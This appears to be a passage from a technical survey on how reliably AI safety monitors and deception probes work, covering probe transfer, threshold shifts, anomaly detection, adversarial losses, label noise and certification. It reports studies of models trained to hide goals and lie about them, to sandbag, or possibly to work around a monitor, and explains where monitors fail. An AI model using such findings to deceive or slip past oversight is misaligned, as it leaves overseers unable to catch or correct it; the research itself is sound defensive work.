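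False positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments. An honest BashArena run by Qwen3.5-397B has about 78 steps, so a monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would raise at least one in more than half of these runs.

Transfer may have worked so much better here than with long prompts partly because of the follow-up question. However unfamiliar the agent's run is, the probe reads the activations at the end of a short exchange like those in its training set. In the domain-adaptation bound, this would reduce the difference between $P$ and $Q$ by changing what the monitor reads. The wording of the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 for the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 for the Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

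Increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to the full set of about 153,000 also raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena for all four types of probe on all three of the largest models. Eleven of the twelve gains were below 0.03, and in three cases the 95% interval included zero.

Training on more varied data helped little, which is some evidence that new kinds of input are not the main danger. The researchers trained 640 probes, holding the number of transcripts fixed and varying the number of families from 1 to 28. More families gave a clear gain in only 16 of 108 comparisons, and most of those gains were over a single family. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 to 28 families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. One possible reason is that 19 of the 28 families follow the same recipe with a follow-up question, so a few of them may cover most of what the rest contain.

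The study also shows that surrogate loss on familiar data can be a poor guide to performance on new data. The table compares the probes' cross-entropy on held-out transcripts, measured in the researchers' tuning runs, with their recall on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false positive rate. The linear and two-layer probes read one model layer at a time, and their losses are averages over six layers. The covariance probe uses averages and correlations of activations across tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers.

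| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra: loss | Nemotron-3 Ultra: recall | Kimi K3: loss | Kimi K3: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.224 | 45.6% | 0.362 | 16.4% |
| Two-layer | 0.163 | 39.2% | 0.346 | 30.5% |
| Covariance | 0.060 | 29.1% | 0.050 | 64.5% |
| Axial | 0.045 | 29.9% | 0.044 | 61.2% |

On Kimi K3, the probes with the lowest loss caught about four times as many steps as the linear probe. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught the most, although its loss was five times that of the axial probe. Each threshold comes from the test episodes, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the reversal.

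A change of format alone can stop the probes from transferring. Only 5.5% of the training transcripts contain the model's written reasoning. When the researchers left the reasoning from earlier steps in the transcripts of Nemotron-3 Nano, the smallest model in its family, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60. The same change altered AUROC by less than 0.02 for the largest model in the family.

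A harder test used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. Nothing in the visible transcript showed whether a statement was false. The axial probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.90 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. That last model had been trained to answer mathematics questions wrongly in English, and its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript contained an example of that behaviour. The researchers suggest that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial would not be a lie.

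### High AUROC with a misplaced threshold

If a new setting raises or lowers all scores by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but the error rates at a fixed threshold can change completely.

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 4 for harmful ones. The AUROC is 0.998, and a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of harmless cases and 99% of harmful ones. If every score falls by 3 in deployment, the same threshold catches only 26% of harmful cases and almost never raises a false alarm. If every score rises by 3, it flags 91% of harmless cases.

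In the example with type D, the monitor's AUROC on $Q$ is 0.86. At a threshold of 0, it misses 29% of harmful exchanges. Moving the threshold to −1.5 would cut the misses to 2% without adding false alarms, because no type has a score between −2 and −1. But the training data give no reason to choose that threshold.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did fix thresholds in advance in two other experiments, setting each at the level that 5% of honest transcripts exceeded in a held-out part of their own dataset. In the first, a hint led the model to abandon an answer that it gave consistently without the hint. For Kimi K3, the two larger Nemotron models and the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of the insincere answers and up to 7% of the honest ones. For the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models, the axial and covariance probes flagged between 20% and 97%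 of honest answers.

The second experiment used political questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. For Kimi K3, the axial and covariance probes flagged every deceptive answer and no honest one, while the two-layer probe flagged 43% of the deceptive answers and the linear probe only 17%. Recall, the share of deceptive answers flagged, was calculated from the score for "Yes" alone, whereas AUROC was calculated from the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No", so the two are not exactly comparable. Subtracting one score from the other may help because it cancels any shift that affects both.

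When harm is rare, a developer can partly correct a monitor's threshold by using recent unlabelled traffic to reset it to the desired false positive rate. This works well if the scores of harmful and harmless inputs shift together. It doesn't help catch a new type of harmful input that scores below most harmless ones, and the developer can't tell which of these situations applies without labelled harmful examples from the new setting.

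### Learning only what is normal

An anomaly detector doesn't need harmful training examples. It learns what harmless inputs look like and flags anything unusual. In the example, it could flag type D just because type D is new. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested this approach on six language models with about 206,000 harmless examples for each.

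Distances in thousands of dimensions are usually a poor guide to what is unusual. The researchers therefore convert activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder, of which about 100 out of 16,384 are active for a typical input. Their simpler method then works as follows:

1. Group the harmless examples into clusters.
2. Keep only the features that are active most often across all harmless examples.
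3. For a new input, find the nearest cluster centre and add up the differences from it over the kept features.
4. Flag the input if the total is above a threshold.

Their second method learns which features to keep in each cluster, along with a small adjustment to the autoencoder. It flags inputs whose activations the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs badly. The figures below compare it with a linear probe trained on both harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers treat as an upper bound on performance. The figures are averages over requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks.

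| Model | AUROC: probe | AUROC: distance | AUROC: reconstruction | Recall at 5% false positives: probe | Recall: distance | Recall: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 96% | 68% | 69% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 91% | 46% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 96% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 95% | 54% | 72% |
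| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 94% | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 88% | 29% | 36% |

Chen and colleagues report that on the five larger models, the best anomaly detector for each model, trained without harmful examples, had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.08 lower than the probe, which was trained with them. At a false positive rate of 5%, however, the reconstruction method's detection rate for harmful cases was 23 to 46 percentage points lower than the probe's on those models. An older method, which fits a mixture of bell curves to the activations, had a slightly higher AUROC than either new method on Qwen3 and GPT-oss. The comparison did not test the probe on kinds of harm missing from its training examples, which is the situation that motivates anomaly detection.

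The distance method can mistake harmless inputs for harmful ones when they are new too. When the researchers added two harmless domains absent from training, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. It was below 0.5 on three of them, which means the method tended to score the new harmless inputs as more unusual than the harmful ones. Depending on the model, it flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless cases.

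A small number of labels was enough to fix most of this problem. The harmful inputs and the new harmless ones each fell into a few clusters, mostly different ones, so the researchers rescaled the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. This raised the AUROC of their two methods to between 0.962 and 0.990 and lowered the false positive rate to at most 4.1%. However, once some of their data is labeled, the new domains are no longer entirely new to the detector, and a domain that appears later could cause the same problem.

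The theory behind the method has a similar limit, because it compares the detector with an ideal one that knows the harmless population exactly but only identifies unusual inputs. Whether these inputs are the harmful ones depends on the harmful population, just as $\lambda$ depends on the labels in $Q$. The researchers bound how often the two detectors' decisions differ on harmless inputs. The number of examples needed to find the right features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, which helps to explain why the method works in such a large space.

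### Inputs chosen to mislead

An attacker can choose inputs after the monitor is in place, so $Q$ may depend on $f$. The standard model lets an adversary move every input by a distance of up to $\gamma$. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, define the adversarial 0-1 loss as 1 if any input within that distance gets the wrong verdict:

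$$\ell_\gamma(f,x,y) = \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\gamma} \mathbf 1\{y f(x') \le 0\}.$$

The adversarial 0-1 risk is the average of this loss over the population. The model covers only small changes to the input. A request disguised in an unfamiliar way may be far from every training example, and would then be closer to type D.

For a linear score with weights of length 1, a move of length $\gamma$ changes the score by at most $\gamma$. The adversarial loss is therefore 1 exactly when the margin is at most $\gamma$. At an input with harm probability $\eta$, the expected adversarial loss for a score $\alpha$ is

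- $1-\eta$ if $\alpha > \gamma$,
- $\eta$ if $\alpha < -\gamma$,
- 1 if $\alpha$ lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, because the adversary can then produce the wrong verdict for either label.

In ordinary classification, the score for an input with $\eta = \tfrac12$ doesn't matter, since both verdicts are equally good. Here, a score far from zero has an expected loss of one half, while a score near zero has a loss of 1. A calibrated surrogate must therefore push the score away from zero even when both labels are equally likely.

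No convex loss does this. At $\eta = \tfrac12$ the expected surrogate loss is

$$\tfrac12\varphi(\alpha) + \tfrac12\varphi(-\alpha),$$

which is convex and has the same value at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. Such a function is never lower than at $\alpha = 0$, which is one of the worst scores available to the monitor. Perfect training can therefore leave the monitor with twice the lowest possible adversarial loss at this input.

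The usual defence in machine learning is to train on the worst input the adversary can reach. For a decreasing loss and a linear score, this replaces $\varphi(m)$ with $\varphi(m-\gamma)$. The new expected loss is still convex and symmetric, so zero is still a minimiser. Restricting the adversary to harmful exchanges, which is more realistic for a monitor, doesn't help either. The expected loss becomes $\tfrac12\varphi(\alpha-\gamma)+\tfrac12\varphi(-\alpha)$, which is lowest at $\alpha = \gamma/2$. At that score, the monitor flags the harmless exchange, and the adversary can still get the harmful one through. Awasthi and colleagues prove under general assumptions that convex losses, and their worst-case versions, are not calibrated for generalised linear models or for networks with one hidden layer.

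The failure extends to other values of $\eta$ near one half. Suppose small changes can move any score in the original three-type example by up to 0.5. The ideal logistic scores are about −3.9 for type A, −0.41 for type B and +2.2 for type C. An adversary can then cause a wrong verdict on every type B exchange, and the adversarial risk is $0.01 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.33$. Lowering the score of type B to −0.6 would reduce the adversarial risk to 0.15 but raise the logistic loss.

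For a loss to be calibrated here, the sum $\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)$ must peak at zero, where the sum for a convex loss has its minimum. Awasthi and colleagues use the term "quasi-concave even" for losses whose sum has a single peak of this kind, and they show that such losses are calibrated under certain conditions. One example is the ramp loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of $\rho$, and stays there. Its sum falls from 2 at a score of zero to 1 at a score of $\pm\rho$. If $\rho$ is larger than $\gamma$, the lowest loss is therefore at a score beyond the adversary's reach. For type B with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, the lowest expected ramp loss within reach is 0.7, compared with 0.4 at a score of −1.

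A nonconvex loss does not always push the monitor's score away from zero at $\eta = \tfrac12$. The S-shaped loss $1-\tanh(km)$ from the section on surrogate loss bounds is classification-calibrated, but its values at $m$ and $-m$ always add up to 2, so the expected loss at $\eta = \tfrac12$ is the same at every score. Shifting the curve to the right, so that the loss starts to fall steeply only at a positive margin, gives this sum the required peak at zero.

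Calibration also guarantees less here, because the proof for ordinary classification treats each input separately. The adversarial loss at one input depends on the scores of all its neighbours, so improving the score of one input can increase the loss at another. Awasthi and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the population, no continuous surrogate is consistent, meaning that driving its risk to the minimum need not do the same for the adversarial risk. Their result contradicts a claim in a 2020 conference paper, where consistency was inferred from calibration for linear classifiers.

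A guarantee does hold for the ramp loss with linear classifiers if some classifier in the set attains the lowest possible surrogate loss and some further conditions are met. A developer would find it hard to verify these conditions for a probe. The ramp loss is also flat for every negative margin, so the cases that the monitor gets wrong contribute nothing to the gradient.

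## When the label or its link to the input changes

Calibration theory concerns the training labels, whether or not they are correct. If the labellers make systematic mistakes, a monitor with no excess surrogate risk reproduces them, because its scores give the probability that an input is labelled "harmful", not the probability that it is harmful.

### Wrong labels

Let $\rho_+$ be the share of harmful exchanges that labellers mark as benign, and $\rho_-$ the share of benign exchanges that they mark as harmful. If these shares are the same for every kind of input, the probability that an input gets the label "harmful" is

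$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_+)\,\eta(x) + \rho_-\,(1-\eta(x)).$$

Suppose labellers miss 30% of harmful exchanges and make no other mistakes. Then $\tilde\eta = 0.7\eta$. A monitor that flags exchanges when $\tilde\eta$ is above 0.5 therefore flags only those with $\eta$ above $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71, so it passes an exchange with a 70% chance of harm.

In the three-type example, this noise lowers the learned probability for type C from 0.9 to 0.63, which does not change any of the monitor's verdicts. But if labellers miss 45% of harmful exchanges, that probability drops to 0.495. A perfectly trained monitor then flags nothing, and its error rises from 15% to 31%.

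Mistakes in the other direction could explain the example monitor's one bad decision. If labellers mark a quarter of benign type B exchanges as harmful, 55% of all type B exchanges are labelled harmful. The monitor gives them exactly that probability, so a developer who checked it against the training labels would find nothing wrong with its treatment of type B.

Noise that depends only on the true class leaves the ideal ranking intact, since $\tilde\eta$ rises with $\eta$ as long as $\rho_+ + \rho_-$ is below 1. The damage is to the threshold. If both classes have the same error rate $\rho$, even the threshold of one half survives, because

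$$\tilde\eta - \tfrac12 = (1-2\rho)\,(\eta - \tfrac12).$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the best rule also stays the same when $\rho$ varies between inputs, provided that it is equal for both classes and below one half at each input. The true excess error is then at most $1/(1-2\rho_{\max})$ times the excess error measured against the noisy labels. With up to 30% of labels wrong, that factor is 2.5. For a monitor whose excess logistic risk on the noisy labels is $\tilde e$, the full bound is

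$$R(f) - R^* \le \frac{\sqrt{2\tilde e}}{1-2\rho_{\max}}.$$

This result doesn't extend to other thresholds. Menon and colleagues show that $\eta$ is above $t$ exactly when $\tilde\eta$ is above $t + \rho(1-2t)$. If 5% of labels are wrong and a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold on the learned probability is 5.9% instead of 1%. A developer who leaves it at 1% will flag everything, because $\tilde\eta$ is never below 5%.

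The result also assumes an unrestricted classifier. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, recount a theorem of Long and Servedio. For some populations that a linear classifier separates perfectly, any amount of symmetric noise can make the trained linear classifier no better than random guessing. The theorem covers the logistic loss and a broad family of other convex losses. Mislabelled cases far from the boundary have a large loss, and training may shift the boundary to reduce that loss.

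One way to avoid this is to use a loss for which $\varphi(m)+\varphi(-m)$ is a constant $C$. The expected loss under symmetric noise is then

$$(1-\rho)\,\varphi(m) + \rho\,\varphi(-m) = (1-2\rho)\,\varphi(m) + \rho C,$$

so noise only rescales and shifts the risk, and the minimiser in any set $H$ stays the same. The S-shaped loss $1-\tanh(km)$ has this property. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the only convex losses with it are straight lines, such as the "unhinged" loss $1-m$, and that a strong penalty on large weights pushes most standard methods towards the same solution.

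This kind of robustness means only that training gives the same classifier with and without noise. In the one-feature example from the section on linear probes, minimising the unhinged loss gives $w$ the sign of $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, which is negative, so the error is 99% even when every label is right.

### Correcting for label errors

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), give two corrections for a developer who knows $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$. The simpler one moves the threshold on the learned probability to

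$$\frac{1-\rho_+ + \rho_-}{2},$$

which is 0.35 when labellers miss 30% of harmful exchanges. The developer can also build this into training by giving cases labelled harmful a weight of 0.65 and cases labelled benign a weight of 0.35.

The other correction changes the loss so that labelling mistakes cancel on average. For a case with label $y$, let $\rho_y$ be the error rate for cases whose true label is $y$, and $\rho_{-y}$ the rate for the other class. The corrected loss is

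$$\tilde\varphi(f,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\varphi(yf) - \rho_y\,\varphi(-yf)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

When 30% of harmful exchanges are mislabelled as benign, an exchange labelled harmful has the loss $(\varphi(f)-0.3\varphi(-f))/0.7$, and an exchange labelled benign keeps its ordinary loss, $\varphi(-f)$. A truly harmful exchange gets the first loss 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, which averages to $\varphi(f)$, the loss it would have with the right label.

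Because this holds for every classifier, minimizing the corrected loss also selects the right classifier from a restricted set, such as linear probes, given enough data. The corrected loss stays convex when the original is the logistic loss, but generally not when it is the hinge loss. The correction increases estimation error, and the bound on that error grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)$. On a synthetic dataset, both corrections gave over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

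Developers rarely know the error rates. In *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, Liu and Tao (2014) observe that the noisy label probabilities put an upper limit on them. The probability of a "benign" label is never below $\rho_+$, so its lowest value over all inputs gives an estimate. The estimate is exact only if some input is certain to be harmful. In the three-type example with 30% of harmful exchanges mislabelled, type C has the lowest probability of a "benign" label, 37%, so the estimate is 37% instead of the true 30%. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) proposes a loss that doesn't require the rates.

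These methods may not help if the mistakes are concentrated in one kind of input, which seems likely when labellers follow a written policy. If labellers mark every harmful exchange that uses a certain disguise as harmless, then $\tilde\eta$ is zero for those exchanges whatever $\eta$ is, and the labels give no evidence of the mistake.

A cruder bound needs no assumptions about the pattern of mistakes. Let $\tilde R(f)$ be the monitor's error rate against the labels and $\nu$ the share of labels that are wrong. Whenever the monitor is wrong about the truth, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so

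$$R(f) \le \tilde R(f) + \nu.$$

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. If so, a probe with a 3% error against those labels has a true error of at most 3.74%. Any certificate computed from imperfect labels must be raised by the label error rate in the same way, which can make the certificate useless for rare harms. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and labellers are wrong about one in 1,000, wrong labels outnumber harmful exchanges ten to one, and the bound can't rule out that the monitor misses every harmful exchange.

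### Labels for deception

Labellers can usually decide whether an exchange is harmful by reading it. To label a statement as deceptive, they must also decide what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. Their concern is strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something.

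On one account, a system believes something to the extent that assuming it does helps to predict its behaviour. Observers can guess an animal's goals (food, safety, mates) and infer its beliefs from its actions. But a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so several combinations may fit the same behaviour.

One difficulty is telling whether misleading behaviour is planned, like a poker player's bluff, or a reflex, like a stick insect's camouflage. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewards favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model comes to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may be planning to get around the monitor, or training may just have made harsher wording a habit. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether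 the behaviour changes as a plan would.

Roleplay is another problem, because many test sets give the model a character with a reason to lie. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of such situations, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also included stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. Writing a lie for a character, as a novelist does, is not deception. Apart from Gemma, the Google models in the study rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than system prompts from real users.

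A prompt can also change what the model believes. When researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under most questioning. But it almost always dropped a MASK character once they said it could stop roleplaying. An answer that contradicts a model's answers elsewhere may therefore be sincere.

One reply is to look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Examples are easier to get because this target is broader than strategic deception, and follow-up questions can elicit a direct lie about many hidden plans. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising but find the same difficulties. Training can make a model say false things by reflex, it is unclear whether fiction counts as false, and the label still depends on a belief that the prompt may have changed.

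A falsehood detector also misses cases where a model misleads people with true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, examines the assumption that deception amounts to lying, which fails in these cases. For a developer who wants to catch deception in general, labelling them honest is one-sided label noise confined to one kind of input.

Labels based on a model's written reasoning have the same weakness. A written intention to deceive is clear evidence, but any deception missing from the written reasoning gets the label "honest". Smith and colleagues think this approach is sound for current models but expect it to become less reliable as models do more reasoning without writing it out. Agents may offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their statements.

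Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, suggest how large $\nu$ might be. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. In many settings, they asked a model a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and counted a contradiction as a possible lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed. Some apparent sycophancy, for example, was random variation in the model's answers.

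If every case has a true label, each disagreement between the old and new labels means one of them is wrong. The error rates of the two sets must therefore add up to at least 25%, so at least one set is wrong 12.5% of the time or more. The new labels are probably better, but the review doesn't establish their error rate. On samples of about ten cases per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator between 60% and 100% of the time.

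### When $\eta$ itself changes

Perfect labels can also go out of date. Suppose a developer revises its usage policy to allow most type B requests, and $\eta$ for type B falls from 0.4 to 0.1. This is concept shift, and it leaves the monitor's inputs, scores and verdicts unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's error on type B | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Monitor's total error | 0.21 | 0.30 |
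| Lowest possible total error | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Excess error | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The excess error quadruples, partly because the monitor makes more mistakes and partly because the task has become easier. This increase cannot be detected from unlabelled traffic. The density ratio is 1 for every type, and the disagreement term $D_H$ in the two-population bound is zero.

At any single input, the monitor's error is either $\eta$ or $1-\eta$, so it changes by exactly the amount that $\eta$ changes. If the inputs keep their frequencies, then

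$$|R_Q(f) - R_P(f)| \le \mathbb{E}\,|\eta_Q(X) - \eta_P(X)|.$$

The right-hand side here is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, which is the full increase from 0.21 to 0.30. This is the label noise bound in another form, because labels that were all correct under the old policy are equivalent to labels that are 9% wrong under the new one. A change in $\eta$ can also help. If type B had become more harmful, with $\eta$ at 0.7, the monitor would have been right to flag it and the excess error would have been zero.

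### Features that track the label only in training

A probe can run into the same trouble even if $\eta(x)$ never changes, because its score $z(x)$ keeps only part of the input. What matters for the probe is the chance of deception among inputs with the same score,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid z(X)=v) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid z(X)=v],$$

and this average depends on how common the different inputs are.

Suppose half of all statements are deceptive. In training, 90% of the deceptive statements and 10% of the honest ones have a theatrical style, and the probe uses only the style. Its error is 10%. If the proportions reverse in use, its error is 90%. The full text determines the label in both populations, so for the full text this is a covariate shift. The largest density ratio between use and training is 9, and the error grows ninefold. If every deceptive training statement were theatrical and every honest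 one plain, the probe would make no training errors, but the density ratio could be infinite and so place no limit on the probe's errors in use.

Jayabahu (2026) tested this extreme case in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker then asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't rely on the letter.

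On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are identical, so a probe trained only on these trials could have learned either one with the same training loss. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one. The table shows how well probes on the final layer ranked rival trials by the true bit.

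| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

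Probes trained on both kinds of trial recovered the truth perfectly, so the AUROC of 0.006 doesn't show that the model had stopped representing it. The last two models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes did not reverse. The labels alone therefore don't determine which feature a probe will follow.

Ordinary validation can't settle this either. In a related test with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. Reversing the worse probe's scores would fix it, but a developer would need labelled rival trials to know that.

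The mixed probes also had about twice as many examples, which may explain some or all of their improvement. The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit from a comparison. Probes trained on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000 in the later layers of an instructed Gemma model, but that model did not deceive reliably. Mixed training also needs labelled examples of deception from the monitored model, which a monitor's developer may not have.

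Most deception probes use a different label. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* tests a method that gives a model simple facts and an instruction to be honest or deceptive, then trains a probe to identify the instruction. These probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in the original tests of strategic deception. But the training label describes the instruction, and a model told to deceive may still tell the truth.

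Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens the probe reads. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. They then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers.

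| Probe | Mean AUROC, ten datasets | AUROC, MASK known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | 0.374 |
| Best single probe on validation data | 0.721 | |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.697 |

The last row is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe by its test results. In a fairer check, they generated data for 16 known types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and the probe designed for each type beat the standard one in 12 cases. Probes trained directly on each of the ten datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them, so the activations separate the two classes. But those probes may rely on quirks of each dataset, so these scores don't show that they detect deception itself.

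In one example, a prompt asked the model to protect Boeing's reputation, but the model answered truthfully about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may react when a model departs from what its role calls for, even if the departure is honest.

Writing style can be a misleading feature too. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On plain text, AUROC was at least 0.998. Across eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm, the average fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest, which is no better than chance. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983.

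The recovery shows that the earlier probes failed because their training data was narrow, but not that the new probes detect lying, because the labels again came from instructions. Kumar found that 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive might not be deceptive, since the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. If the honest half of the data has no mistakes, 15% to 20% of all labels would misstate whether the model lied. By the simple bound, a probe that predicts the instruction perfectly could be wrong about lying just as often.

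Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training set but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and combining more datasets didn't close the gap. Variety may have helped in Kumar's case because each new style appeared with both honest and deceptive answers, so style stopped predicting the label. Adding another type of lie can instead introduce a new misleading cue, such as a denial of ability in the examples where a model pretends to be incapable.

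A developer can also remove misleading features from the probe's input. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on roleplayed deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, a simulated trader reports on an illegal trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs badly. The researchers reduced the activations to their top 100 principal components (the main directions of variation), then searched for a small subset of these on which a probe trained on the same data transferred well.

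| AUROC on | All activations | 8–15 chosen components | Probe trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Trading question | 0.874 | | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

Restricting the probe improved it, the opposite of what we would expect from approximation error alone. The smaller set $H$ can't fit the training population better, but it excludes features that predict the label only in that population. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help, and those components seemed to carry surface features of the roleplay data.

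The search used labelled examples from the new domains, so its results show what is possible but not what a developer could achieve without such examples. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read the training examples at each end of every component and rate how well the contrast between them would carry over to other settings. The 19 highest-rated components raised AUROC to 0.881 on trading reports, which was 78% of the improvement from the search, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging, which was 25% of the improvement there.

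## Certificates from labelled and unlabelled samples

Counting a finished monitor's mistakes on labelled cases estimates its error without relying on the unobservable $R_\varphi^*$. A certificate turns this count into an upper bound on the true error that holds with a stated confidence, whatever loss the developer used in training.

### Counting misses

Suppose a fixed monitor misses $k$ of $n$ harmful cases, which the developer drew independently from deployed traffic. The exact binomial bound on its miss rate is the largest $p$ for which

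$$\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n,p) \le k\big) \ge \delta.$$

If the true miss rate were higher than this bound, a count of $k$ or fewer misses would have a probability below $\delta$, so the bound is wrong for at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples. When the monitor misses nothing, the condition becomes $(1-p)^n \ge \delta$. Since $0.9^{29}$ is just below 0.05, 29 harmful cases without a miss are enough to certify a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed rate, but it would need 150 cases.

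If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, someone has to label about 290,000 randomly sampled exchanges to find the 29 harmful cases. A good monitor may also fail a test with so few cases. The table shows what it takes to certify a miss rate below 10%, and how often a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would pass.

| Misses allowed | Harmful cases needed | Random exchanges to label | Chance that the 5% monitor passes |
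|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 290,000 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 460,000 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 610,000 | 41% |
| 11 | 180 | 1.8 million | about 80% |

The developer has to choose the monitor and its threshold before looking at these cases. A developer who uses the same cases to pick the best of 20 candidates has to divide $\delta$ by 20, which raises the number of cases needed from 29 to 57.

Total error is much easier to certify. If the monitor in the three-type example makes 210 mistakes on 1,000 fresh exchanges, the binomial bound on its error is about 23%, whereas dividing its logistic loss by $\ln 2$ gave a bound of 53%.

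### Cheaper ways to find harmful cases

Labelling only the exchanges that the monitor passed barely reduces the number of labels needed, even though every miss is among them. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a 10% miss rate means that one exchange in 100,000 is a missed harm. Ruling out a higher miss rate takes about 300,000 labelled exchanges with no harm among them.

It is better to have a stronger, slower classifier select suspicious traffic for labelling. Suppose it flags 1% of exchanges and these contain 95% of all harm. Nearly 1 in 100 flagged exchanges is then harmful, so finding 29 harmful cases takes only about 3,050 labels. But the certificate covers only the harm that the stronger classifier flags. If the monitor misses all the rest, its overall miss rate could be as high as 14.5%.

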